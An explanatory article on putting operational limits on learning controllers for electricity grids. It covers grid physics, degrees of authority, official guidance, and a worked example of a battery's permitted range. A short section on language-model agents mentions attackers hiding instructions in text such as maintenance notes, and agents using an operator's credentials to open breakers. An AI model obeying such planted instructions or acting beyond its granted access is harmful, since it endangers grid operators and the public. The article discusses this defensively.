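# Setting and enforcing operational limits on learning systems that control energy infrastructure

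## What learning systems control in energy infrastructure, and the limits already in place

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from one second to the next, and automatic equipment has done most of that matching for decades. Machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote, came later, mainly to forecast demand. It now also forecasts wind and solar output, suggests actions to control-room staff and, in some places, directly sets the output of batteries, cooling plant and voltage equipment. A system that controls equipment directly, using a model fitted to data or trained by trial and error, is a *learning controller*. The target values it sends to devices, such as 4 MW of battery charging, are *setpoints*.

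A setpoint's safety depends on how it affects physical quantities like current, voltage, frequency, temperature and stored energy. The bounds on these quantities are called *operating limits*. They existed long before anyone proposed a learning controller, which has to work within them.

### Balance, voltage and heat

Large grids run on alternating current, at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in most of the world and 60 Hz in North America. The big generators in gas, nuclear and hydro plants spin in step with that frequency. If consumers draw more power than the turbines put in, the shortfall comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A surplus speeds them up. In the first moments after a sudden loss, the fall follows a short formula:

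rate of change of frequency = nominal frequency × power imbalance ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

If a 1,000 MW power station drops out of a 50 Hz grid whose machines hold 200,000 megawatt-seconds of rotational energy, frequency starts to fall at 0.125 Hz a second. Great Britain's operator tries to keep frequency within 0.2 Hz of 50 Hz in normal operation, and relays there begin cutting off consumers at 48.8 Hz. If nothing responded, frequency would leave the normal range in under two seconds and reach 48.8 Hz in about ten. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add no rotational energy of this kind, so the same loss makes frequency fall faster as they replace older plants.

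Voltage varies from point to point on the network, and the allowed band is typically 5 or 10% either side of the nominal value. It falls at the far end of a heavily loaded line and rises where rooftop solar feeds power back into the grid. Operators keep it within the band by changing transformer ratios, switching capacitors in and out, and having generators and inverters (the electronics between a battery or solar panel and the grid) supply or absorb reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields but delivers no net energy. Low voltage can get worse because some equipment draws more current to make up the lost power, which lowers the voltage further. High voltage damages insulation and can make generators disconnect, which is roughly how the Iberian blackout of April 2025 spread.

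Heat also limits how much current equipment can carry. The heat produced in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so a 20% overload means 44% more heat. An overheated line stretches and sags towards whatever is underneath it, and overheating ages a transformer's insulation. Each line and transformer therefore has a thermal rating, which is the current it can carry continuously, and often a higher rating for short periods of perhaps fifteen minutes. Thermal limits usually leave a person more time to act than the other two kinds of limit.

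Lines and generators can fail without warning, and when a line fails, the power it carried shifts immediately to the remaining paths. Operators therefore run the grid so that every element is within its limits now and would stay within them if any one other element failed. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion (N elements, minus one). For example, two parallel lines rated at 1,000 MW each could carry 2,000 MW between them, but under N-1 the operator limits their combined flow to about 1,000 MW, because either line may have to carry all of it. The limit can be somewhat higher if the lines' short-term rating leaves time to reduce the flow after a failure.

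When two parallel lines rated at 1,000 MW each carry a total of 1,400 MW, each runs at 70% of its rating, every meter reads normal and no relay operates. But if a fault disconnects one line, the other will be overloaded by 40%, and only a calculation of flows after the fault reveals this risk in advance. A controller that is rewarded for moving power and trained only on measured currents could easily learn to use the capacity that should be kept spare for such a fault.

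### Layers of control, by speed

The equipment and people that keep a grid within these limits work at very different speeds.

| Layer | Time to act | What does the work today | Where a learned model can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds to seconds | Relays and circuit breakers | Recognising one type of fault; choosing relay settings in advance |
| Local automatic control | Under a second to about a minute | Generator governors, voltage regulators, inverters, transformer tap-changers | Choosing a battery's output or an inverter's voltage target |
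| Dispatch | Minutes | An optimisation program and the operators who supervise it | Forecasts for the program; quicker approximations of its calculations; proposals to operators |
| Planning | Hours to days | Engineers' studies, plant schedules, maintenance plans | Demand, wind and solar forecasts; ranking of risks and repairs |

*Protection* means independent devices, mostly relays, that disconnect equipment when a physical limit is passed, whatever any controller commands. On a transmission line, they typically clear a short circuit within about a tenth of a second. Their independence makes them the backstop for every learning controller, but they are a poor substitute for limits on its commands. A relay that trips a line to protect it also removes that line from the grid. N-1 planning is meant to ensure that the grid can survive one such loss, but ordinary relays don't measure whether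 it could survive the next.

Learned models have a small role even in this layer. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a review by PSRC, the relaying and control committee of the engineers' institute IEEE, lists two existing applications. The first is a neural network (a model built from many simple weighted sums) that detects a lingering arc. When lightning causes a fault on one of a line's three conductors, the relay can open that conductor alone and reclose it shortly afterwards. The two live conductors may keep a weak arc burning in the meantime, and reclosing onto it fails. The neural network uses electrical measurements to determine whether the arc has gone out. The second application is a search program that proposes relay settings before the relay goes into service, which the review illustrates with a 115 kV line.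 Neither application controls how much power flows where. The review lists more ambitious ideas as emerging applications, including a wide-area controller, trained by trial and error, for a grid with a wind farm.

The next layer up runs mostly on written rules. A generator governor with a typical "4% droop" setting automatically changes output by its full rating for a 4% change in frequency, so a 100 MW unit with spare capacity adds 5 MW when a 50 Hz grid falls by 0.1 Hz. A learning controller for a battery usually sits just above this kind of logic. It picks the setpoint, and the inverter's fixed program handles the fast response.

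Dispatch covers the whole grid. In Texas, an optimisation program computes about every five minutes the cheapest combination of power station outputs that respects the limits on the lines, including the limits that would apply after a failure. A related calculation, security-constrained optimal power flow, takes so long that the Texan operator, ERCOT, has to restrict how many cases it studies in real time. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes using machine learning to speed up this calculation and study more cases. That seems reasonable, but a learned approximation that is right in nearly every case can still miss a line that would overload. It is safer to use the approximation to choose which cases get the full calculation than to use it in place of that calculation.

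Mistakes at the planning layer are the easiest to correct because there is time to check the numbers. But they can also go unnoticed and leave too little generating capacity ready for the following afternoon.

### Forecasts, advice and commands

How dangerous a model's mistakes are depends more on what stands between its output and the equipment than on which layer the model sits in.

A forecast estimates something the forecaster does not control, such as tomorrow's demand, the wind at six o'clock or the charge left in other companies' batteries. Advice is a proposed action, which a person accepts, changes or ignores. A command goes to a device, which carries it out. The three need different safeguards, but descriptions of "AI in grid operations" routinely fail to distinguish them.

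Forecasting is often harmless, but a forecast that feeds directly into an automatic dispatch program changes the output of power stations without anyone approving it. ERCOT describes a related problem in its electricity market, where most pricing anomalies came from erroneous input data to the dispatch program, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. The faulty inputs had various origins and were not failures of a learned forecast, so the case is not evidence about forecasting models. It does show that bad data can pass through a correct program for months before anyone notices.

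Advice has the opposite weakness. The operator formally makes the decision, but one with thirty alarms and two minutes to respond may accept whatever the system recommends, which makes the advice close to a command. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the international power engineering association CIGRÉ, raises this concern by analogy with financial markets, where the World Economic Forum had warned of over-reliance on the technology and a shrinking role for human judgment.

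When a system issues commands, nobody is there to catch an error in time, so the limits have to be built into the machinery. How far an organisation should go along this scale is a separate decision. It is important to ask at the outset which of the three a proposed system does, and to ask again after each software update.

### How the models learn, and why nobody can read their rules

Most forecasting uses *supervised learning*. Engineers give the program past inputs paired with the outcomes that followed, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to those outcomes, usually by reducing the average squared error. ERCOT uses it to forecast the state of charge of every battery on its system and the demand of large flexible consumers. The forecasts run two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and are refreshed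 every hour. The tool averages the predictions of seven different models. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but seven models fitted to the same mild years will probably make similar errors in a hard freeze. A separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

In *reinforcement learning* there are no right answers to copy. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shapes a *policy*, a mapping from the current situation to an action, that earns the highest expected total:

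expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. For a battery, the situation might be the stored energy, the hour and the electricity price. The action is a charging or discharging setpoint, and the reward is the money earned minus the cost of wear. Early training should take place in a simulator because the program chooses bad actions at first. A designer can add a penalty for breaking an operating limit, but the trained policy may still break the limit when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty, or by mistake in a situation that training never covered.

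Neither kind of model has its rules written down, which is a problem once it controls something. PSRC gives a four-line example of the older style, which uses written rules. A current above twice its reference value counts as high, a voltage below 0.9 of its reference value counts as low, and either condition means a fault. An engineer can dispute the figure of 2, and a technician can test the device at 1.99 and 2.01 times the reference current. Both will then know how the rule treats a current of 5 times the reference.

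Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve: y = φ(b + Σwᵢxᵢ). The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Anyone with the file can print every weight, but no line of the printout corresponds to a rule such as "current above twice its reference value". If the network has such a threshold, it results from thousands of multiplications and can shift when the other inputs change. Tests at 1.99 and 2.01 times the reference value show only what the network does at those two points, with the other inputs at the values used in the test.

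Learned models vary in how readable they are. A small decision tree can be read as a list of if-then questions. For less readable models, ERCOT put considerable hope in "explainable AI", methods that explain individual outputs. One of them, SHAP, gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Another, LIME, fits a simple model around a single prediction. These methods may be a real help to an operator trying to understand why the program is proposing a particular action. But they put no bound on what it will propose in conditions nobody has tested, and that bound is what matters most for a controller that issues commands.

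PSRC also distinguishes offline from online learning, which matters to anyone accepting such a system. In offline learning, engineers train the model once on a fixed body of data, and it stays as it was when they tested it. In online learning, the model's weights keep changing as new data arrive. This lets the model adapt to a changing grid, but it is then no longer the model that engineers tested for acceptance.

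### Extent of use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were already investigating neural networks for predicting grid demand in 1990, according to Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*. PSRC describes learned models as long established in forecasting and scheduling. In late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRÉ surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. Its working group then selected five uses of learning systems based on their maturity and the sector's interest in them: forecasting renewable generation, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congested lines. Most of these uses are forecasting, inspection or support for a human decision.

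Grid operators' accounts since then are consistent with this. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, reported in August 2025 that the battery and large-consumer forecasts were in service and a detector for pricing anomalies was in development. The same document mentions battery optimisation, frequency control and voltage control by reinforcement learning only in a table of possible uses across the industry. ERCOT says adoption is slow, partly because models are hard to interpret. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, uses a tool that helps staff check applications from new power plants. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists forecasting, outage planning, transformer health and operator training among other possible uses for such tools. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says, "We're not talking about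 autonomous operation of the grid."

Much of the newest work also stops short of that line. Walton (2026) reported in December, in *Machine Learning Curves*, that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for planning new grid connections. According to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, but this funding does not mean that operators already rely on the tools.

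The British evidence is a little harder to interpret. Yu (2026), the UK government's AI Champion for clean energy, drew on some 80 survey responses and more than 40 expert interviews for the *Interim AI Adoption Plan*. Tools "to control and operate the grid" come first among the prominent current uses, a category broad enough to include forecasts and advice as well as commands. Yu also finds that promising applications often stay in trials. The plan is clearer about autonomy, which it defines as certain grid functions running automatically within set parameters and safety frameworks. It says that autonomy, along with risk-based operation and greater decentralisation, is "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". As a statement about learning systems, this agrees with what the American operators report. It cannot be true of all automation, because governors and relays have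 run automatically within set parameters for generations.

On this evidence, no learning system routinely controls a transmission network directly. None of these operators describes such a system setting flows or voltages on the high-voltage grid, and PJM explicitly rules out autonomous operation. Operators in some countries publish less, so an unreported exception is possible. The arc detector is a partial exception because a trained network helps time the reclosing of a line, but it performs only one narrow recognition task within a protection scheme that engineers otherwise wrote by hand.

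Direct control is further along in single buildings, industrial sites and batteries than in the wider grid, because a mistake there loses one owner money before it interrupts a region's supply. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes AI as turning facilities, buildings and storage into "autonomous energy managers". One of its two authors leads utility work at the consultancy Accenture, and the phrase is better read as a description of where the technology is heading than of how much is installed. The records of individual pilots are stronger evidence of current use.

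There is also a large financial incentive to expand the use of AI. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could release up to 175 GW of extra transmission capacity from existing lines, in a scenario that assumes many of today's barriers fall. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* identifies digital skills and data as the main barriers to adopting AI in the energy sector. Record-keeping is a more specific problem for utilities. Most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why", an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*. That is an inconvenience when the system ranks maintenance jobs, but after an unexplained command to a substation, investigators would have very little evidence to work with.

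## Deciding how much authority to give the system

Forecasts, advice and commands need different safeguards. It also helps to split commands according to what a person can do about them, because a program that asks an operator before it switches a capacitor has far less authority than one that adjusts a battery's output every second with no operator present.

The *permitted range* is the set of commands a learning controller may issue at a given moment, for example, anything between 4 MW of charging and 6 MW of discharging. An *override* is an operator's action that cancels or replaces a command. The *fallback controller* is the simpler, well-understood controller that takes over when an operator or a monitoring program switches the learning controller off.

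| Degree of authority | A task that suits it | What the operator must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | Predicting tomorrow's demand | Compare the forecast with another one and replace it before dispatch uses it |
| Recommendation | Suggesting ways to relieve an overloaded line | Reach a decision without the system |
| Command after approval | Switching a capacitor bank | See the expected effect and refuse, with the equipment staying as it was |
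| Supervised control: commands within a permitted range, with a person able to intervene | Adjusting a building's chilled-water temperature | Notice a bad command, override it and hand over to the fallback controller |
| Unsupervised control: commands faster than a person can intervene | Correcting voltage at a solar inverter within a second | Set the range beforehand, switch the controller off and know what takes over |

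The boundaries blur in practice. Suppose a system proposes an action and carries it out unless someone objects within two minutes. A vendor may call this approval, but silence is enough to move the equipment, so it is really supervised control and needs a permitted range. Supervision, in turn, is only real if a person can act in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

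If a display refreshes every four seconds, the operator reads the alarm after thirty seconds, and a phone call to the site takes two minutes, the left-hand side is about two and a half minutes. That is fast enough for a warming office, but too slow for a fall in grid frequency, even with a stop button on the wall. In the earlier example of a lost power station, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz in about ten seconds.

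A system can have a different degree of authority for each action it takes. A battery controller might change output by up to 2 MW on its own but need approval for anything larger. Its owner might also withdraw permission to make the smaller changes alone during a storm or while a nearby line is out for maintenance. A reviewer therefore learns much more from a list of the system's possible actions, with the degree of authority for each, than from the label "semi-autonomous".

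### What decides the degree

The first thing to assess is the harm the controller could do by issuing the worst command within its permitted range, at the worst moment, until someone stopped it. How likely the trained model is to issue that command is a separate question and much harder to answer. If the owner can tolerate the worst permitted command, the quality of the training affects money more than safety. The great advantage of a tight range is that it limits the damage without anyone having to understand the model.

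Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, also put consequences first. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need a hybrid design with fallback and manual conditions, while low-consequence ones such as customer energy reports can be more automated. The laboratory's later guide for utilities, *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), sorts possible uses by four levels of consequence and three of technical readiness, and has the utility choose engineering controls by consequence.

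How much authority to give the system depends on how quickly a mistake would cause damage, as well as how severe the damage would be. A person has time to intervene in a mistake that unfolds over an hour, but not in one that unfolds within a second. For the faster kind, the owner has to either narrow the range of commands the system can issue until the worst one is tolerable, or leave the job to a written rule.

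Another consideration is whether the effect of an action can be undone, which is harder than reversing the command. Suppose a 10 MW battery stores 20 MWh, and its operator has promised the grid 10 MW for an hour in the evening. If the controller discharges it at full power for ninety minutes in the afternoon, 5 MWh remain, half of what the operator promised. The operator can stop the discharge instantly, but there may not be enough time or spare network capacity to replace the lost energy before evening.

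A fallback controller makes mistakes in the other decisions about authority less serious, provided it can take over from the state the learning controller leaves the plant in. A thermostat can take over a building at almost any temperature, but a fixed schedule that assumes a full battery can't take over when the battery is empty.

The easiest of these questions to overlook is how many sites act at once. A single 5 kW home battery poses no threat to a grid. But if one company's model runs 100,000 of them, and a faulty update switches them all from discharging to charging, the grid loses 500 MW of supply and gains 500 MW of demand, the same 1,000 MW imbalance as the lost power station.

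US regulators have started to address this problem when an attacker causes it. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) concerns CIP-003-11, a security standard meant to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack through many low-impact systems. It adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their credentials in transit and detect malicious communications. A faulty update from the legitimate vendor could pass all of these checks and have the same physical effect as an attack. The vendor may also be the only party that knows how much generation it controls in total. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary of a staff report from the US federal energy regulator, FERC, reports that auditors found affiliates and vendors with aggregated control of generation. So someone has to set a limit for the fleet as well as for each site.

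### A building, a battery and a transmission line

Cooling an ordinary office is the mildest case. Suppose the controller picks a chilled-water temperature between 6 and 12 °C every few minutes. At worst, it holds the water at 12 °C through the hottest afternoon of the year, and the rooms become uncomfortably warm over an hour or two. Lowering the water temperature fixes this, the old building controls can take over at any point, and only one building is affected. Supervised control is therefore suitable, and a technician with a phone can act as the supervisor.

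The same software needs different limits in a data centre, where heat can build up quickly. If cooling stopped in a hall with 1 MW of computers and 5,000 cubic metres of air, the air would warm by one degree every six seconds if it absorbed all the heat. The racks, the floor and the cold water in the pipes slow this down, but staff may still have only minutes to respond. The permitted range should therefore exclude any command that stops the cooling, and a temperature threshold should trigger the fallback controller without waiting for anyone. In both buildings, commands that are harmless individually can cause harm in sequence. Starting a compressor is normal, but starting it forty times in an hour can wreck it, so the permitted range has to limit how often commands are issued as well as the values they set.

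For the 10 MW battery, the worst single command is a jump from full charging to full discharging. The inverter can make this 20 MW swing in under a second, and the resulting step in local voltage would be over before an operator saw it. If the owner limits the controller to changing output by 1 MW a minute, the same swing takes twenty minutes, which can make supervision possible by giving a person watching the battery a real chance to stop it. The learning controller can then no longer respond to sudden events, but the inverter's written frequency rule still can. The battery also needs a minimum level of stored energy ahead of its evening commitment. Its fallback could be a gradual return to zero output, since an abrupt return would cause another step in power. An operator with fifty such batteries under one model controls 500 MW and also needs a cap on their combined change in output.

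Switching on a transmission network does poorly on nearly every criterion. Operators sometimes open a line to divert power onto other paths and relieve an overload elsewhere. If they open the wrong one of two heavily loaded parallel lines, the other is immediately overloaded, as in the earlier N-1 example. A ramp limit cannot soften this because a breaker is either open or closed. Reclosing the breaker may also fail because the voltages on its two sides can drift so far out of step that a checking relay blocks the attempt. Closing the wrong breaker could energise a line that a crew is working on. The natural fallback, leaving the network as it is, does little to help once a bad action has been taken.

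A learned model can still help by searching thousands of switching options for a few good ones. It should only be allowed to recommend them, or to carry one out after approval, and a conventional N-1 calculation should test each proposal before the operator sees it. The automatic switching that some transmission networks use after particular failures is a poor precedent for letting a model select the switching action, because engineers specified in advance which breaker opens after which event.

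### Official advice

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other cyber and security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. *Operational technology* (OT) is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether a particular use makes sense in the plant, to establish governance and assurance, and to build in oversight and failsafe practices.

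The agencies place AI uses on the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site into layers. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators, level 1 local controllers, level 2 supervision of a single process, and level 3 supervision of the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models typically belong at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

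CISA and its partners advise limiting "active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", both for safety and because of delays. They warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend failsafe mechanisms that return the process to traditional automation or manual control, thresholds that trigger the return, and contracts that let the operator disable a product's AI features.

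The agencies chose "limit" rather than the stronger "forbid", and their examples show why. At level 1 they list local controllers that already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing, which would often be too fast for a person to approve. Yet the two cases they work through in detail both involve predictive maintenance, where the model produces warnings and recommendations. The guidance is voluntary, and it gives no method for deciding how wide a battery's permitted range should be or how many seconds count as time to intervene.

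NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, addressed control rooms more directly in a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It recommended using the technology to support system operators, with people keeping authority over decisions. The white paper is not binding, and binding rules on this point have been slow to follow. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected standards to lag behind adoption. NERC has since also turned to AI's power consumption. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, covers NERC's November 2026 proposal to FERC on data centres and similar loads. The new CIP-003-11 controls deal with remote access. None of this specifies how much a learning controller may do by itself, so the owner has to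 decide and be able to defend the decision.

### Should a person approve every action?

Many people in the industry want a person to approve the system's actions. PJM's chief strategy officer has ruled out autonomous operation of the grid, and Jones and colleagues describe AI as an analytical assistant that augments human judgment without replacing operational expertise. The best argument for approval is that a person may notice something nobody thought to include in the limits, such as smoke, a crew on site or a meter reading that hasn't changed all morning.

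The opposing case is that these systems make too many decisions for people to review. A controller that sends a setpoint every four seconds sends 21,600 a day. Even at one setpoint every five minutes for each battery, a fleet of fifty needs 14,400 a day. Nobody can examine that many proposals, and an operator who clicks through them isn't checking them. On this view, the limits have to be automatic. The UK plan takes the same approach in its definition of autonomy, which refers to set parameters.

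The two camps mostly have different actions in mind. Requiring a person to approve each command is sensible for transmission switching but unworkable for inverter voltage, which has to be adjusted too quickly. For actions in between, a person can approve the permitted range instead of each command. An operator might decide at two o'clock that the battery may move between 4 MW of charging and 6 MW of discharging until three, and the controller then acts freely within that range. The operator still makes a real decision and has time to make it.

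Automatic limits are needed whether or not a person approves each command, because approvers will sometimes let a bad one through. Governors and inverters already act too fast for human approval by following written rules, so the need for speed doesn't by itself justify using a learned model. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask whether an established technology would meet the need before they turn to AI, and owners should apply that test most strictly to unsupervised control. Anyone who proposes unsupervised control should be able to show what the learned model gains over written rules, and that the worst permitted command is tolerable with nobody watching.

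### Language-model agents

The learning controller discussed so far produces a number, such as a battery's output in megawatts, which another program can compare with a range. A *language-model agent* is software in which a large language model decides what steps to take and carries them out through other programs. Its output might be a database query, a piece of code, a message to a colleague or a switching instruction. These outputs can't be checked against a simple range, so most of the reasoning about worst permitted commands no longer holds unless someone first restricts what the agent can access.

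Language models also bring problems that a battery controller doesn't have. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers, and a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. The models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. An attacker can hide instructions in text the model will read, such as a maintenance note. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

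A February 2026 post on Energy Central, a website for power professionals, goes further. It argues that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, because nobody can definitively audit a large language model or definitively fix a problem in one. The post also rejects suggestions that the access standard, CIP-004, be rewritten so that agents could receive access to critical systems the way employees do after background checks and training.

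The conclusion about access is right, but the argument from auditing would also rule out a large neural network that runs a battery, since nobody can fully audit that either. The battery network is acceptable because a separate program can limit its output. An agent logged in with an operator's credentials has no such limit and can do whatever the operator's account allows, which in a control room may include opening breakers. Auditors have already taken up the issue, as Ampyx Cyber lists AI tools' access under the current version of CIP-004 among the topics of FERC's 2026 audit report.

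Agents can still do useful work at the lower degrees of authority. Siemens (2026) is marketing "agentic" transmission planning, a task where engineers have time to check the results. In a control room, an agent could search procedures or draft a summary of a disturbance from exported data, though even these uses call for some caution. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, lists reluctance to oversimplify and deference to specialists among the principles for running a grid reliably. A fluent summary can oversimplify a disturbance and make operators less likely to consult a specialist.

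Whoever installs such an agent should give it its own identity in the logs, as CISA and its partners advise, and send it data through a one-way link so it has no route back into the plant. If the owner later wants it to propose battery setpoints, it can submit them to the same range check as any other controller, but it should not have the inverter's password.

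## Turning equipment and network ratings into limits on commands

A range check needs limits to compare commands with. Most of the information for setting them is already on nameplates, in connection agreements and in the network company's studies, but little of it is written as limits on commands. For example, a transformer's rating limits the total current through it. When a learning controller sends setpoints to a battery that shares the transformer with many other pieces of equipment, someone has to calculate the battery's setpoint limits from the transformer's rating, allowing for the other equipment.

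### From a rating to a permitted range

The first step is to list every operating limit that a command could break. For a battery, these are the inverter's power rating, the safe range of stored energy, the thermal rating of each cable and transformer between the battery and the grid, and the voltage band at the connection. If a transformer is one of a pair, the N-1 criterion applies and the limit is what one of them can carry alone. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which count reactive power as well as real power, so a 20 MVA transformer that already carries 5 MVA of reactive power has room for only about 19.4 MW of real power.

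The engineer then subtracts margins. The *forecast margin* is the part of a limit left unused because a forecast may be wrong, and a measurement margin does the same for meters that read slightly low or late. After allowing for everything else that uses the equipment, what remains is the room for the controlled device:

largest charging setpoint = rating − forecast load − forecast margin − measurement margin

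Voltage limits take an extra step, because converting them into kilowatts requires a model of the network. On a short low-voltage line, the voltage rise is roughly the exported power times the line's resistance, divided by the voltage. If the wires to a house with a 230-volt supply have a resistance of 0.4 ohms there and back, and the voltage can rise by 10 volts before reaching its limit, the house can export about 230 × 10 ÷ 0.4 = 5,750 watts. When several limits constrain the same setpoint, the tightest one applies.

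Commands that stay within an upper and a lower bound can still damage equipment. The limits also need to include a ramp limit, like the one that slowed the battery's swing earlier, and a cap on switching operations, which wear out transformer tap-changers as well as compressors. A capacitor bank needs several minutes to discharge before it is switched back on, so its limits should include a minimum wait before reconnection.

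The range should also specify which devices the controller may address and which quantities it may change in each. A battery controller usually needs to write only one value, the inverter's power target. It should not write to the inverter's protection settings or to a nearby breaker, even with values that look normal.

Finally, each command needs an expiry time. Without one, a battery commanded to charge at 4 MW will keep charging after the communication link fails, while the load on the transformer climbs towards its evening peak.

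### A worked example

Suppose a 10 MW battery that stores 40 MWh shares a 20 MW transformer with local customers, whose forecast load for the next interval is 14 MW. The owner has set a forecast margin of 1.5 MW, based on how far past forecasts have missed, and a measurement margin of 0.5 MW. The most the battery may charge at is:

20 − 14 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 4 MW

The inverter could charge the battery at 10 MW, but the transformer doesn't have enough spare capacity to supply that. Discharging reduces the load on the transformer because the battery supplies some of the local load. Even if the local load were 2 MW below forecast, discharging at 10 MW would leave the transformer importing 2 MW, so the inverter's rating is the limit. If the local load were only 3 MW, the same discharge would export 7 MW through the transformer, which the connection agreement might not allow.

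The owner keeps the charge between 10% and 90%, or 4 and 36 MWh, to slow the battery's ageing. The owner has also promised the grid 10 MW for an hour. At 95% efficiency, delivering 10 MWh takes about 10.5 MWh out of the cells, so the floor for ordinary use is:

4 + 10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 14.5 MWh

That leaves the controller about 21.5 MWh to work with, a little over half of what the owner paid for.

The setpoint limit that keeps a battery above its energy floor depends on how long the command will last. With 15 MWh stored, the battery can deliver about 0.45 MWh before it reaches the floor, which allows 5.4 MW for a five-minute command. If a lost link could leave the command running for fifteen minutes, the limit has to be 1.8 MW. A longer expiry time therefore lowers the discharge limit when the battery is low.

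The last number is a ramp limit of 2 MW a minute. A battery discharging at 3 MW can be discharging at 1 to 5 MW a minute later, and the full swing from 4 MW of charging to 10 MW of discharging takes seven minutes. Ramping down from full discharge takes five minutes and draws another 0.44 MWh from the cells, so the controller has to start reducing the discharge before the stored energy reaches the floor.

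The permitted range for this interval might be written as follows. The last three rows are illustrative choices that do not follow from the arithmetic.

| Quantity | Limit on commands | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | 4 MW at most | Transformer rating, load and margins |
| Discharging | 10 MW at most | Inverter rating |
| Stored energy | 14.5 to 36 MWh | Battery ageing and the promised hour |
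| Rate of change | 2 MW a minute | Local voltage and time to intervene |
| Changes of direction | Six a day | Battery wear |
| Device and value | The inverter's power target only | The controller's task |
| Expiry | Five minutes, then a ramp to zero | How fast the local load can change |

These limits can conflict. Suppose the battery is charging at 4 MW when a large customer starts up unexpectedly and the load jumps to 17 MW. The transformer now carries 21 MW, and the charging formula allows only 1 MW of charging. At 2 MW a minute, the battery needs 90 seconds to slow to that rate. A transformer can usually tolerate that, but the owner should decide in advance which limit may be exceeded, and it often makes sense to let the battery move away from a limit faster than toward one. If the load reached 19 MW, the formula would give −1 MW, so the battery would have to discharge to restore the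 margins. Zero output would then be outside the allowed range, even though people tend to assume it is always safe.

Energex's *Dynamic Connections on Dedicated Transformer Connections* (2024) applies similar arithmetic to larger customers in Queensland with their own transformer. They may install solar and battery inverters totalling twice the transformer's rating, so the control system has to prevent overloads. Exports may reach 100% of the rating and imports 120%, because solar can export at full power for hours while consumption fluctuates. A separate relay, set at up to 120%, disconnects the site if an overload lasts 30 seconds. The control limit and the relay setting can therefore be the same for imports, and a controller that imported up to its limit would risk tripping the relay. Staying below the limit by a margin for measurement error would avoid this.

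### Fixed limits and dynamic operating envelopes

The 4 MW figure is valid only as long as the 14 MW forecast is. An owner who wanted one charging limit for the whole year would have to base it on the year's highest load. If that were 18 MW, the battery could never charge.

Australian households with rooftop solar have had a milder version of this problem. Network companies generally set fixed export limits at a level that is safe when the network is congested, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Insights into Australia's growing two-way energy system* (2024). The limit for a house is usually about 5 kW and applies at every hour of the year, although the average new solar system is larger than 9 kW.

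The alternative is a *dynamic operating envelope*, a limit on a site's imports or exports that the local network company recalculates as conditions change. The envelope sets a permitted range at the customer's meter, and the household or its controller can run the equipment behind the meter in any way that stays within that range.

SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) describes the main field trial, which began in South Australia and Victoria in September 2021. Every 15 minutes, SA Power Networks' software estimated the load and solar output at each connection and added them up for each of more than 75,000 local transformers. It compared each total with the reverse flow the transformer could accept before customers' voltage rose too high, then shared the spare capacity equally among the participating customers, at between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase. On average, devices had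 an export limit of 10 kW, or their full capacity, 99.4% of the time, whereas the fixed alternative for the same homes was 1.5 kW all year.

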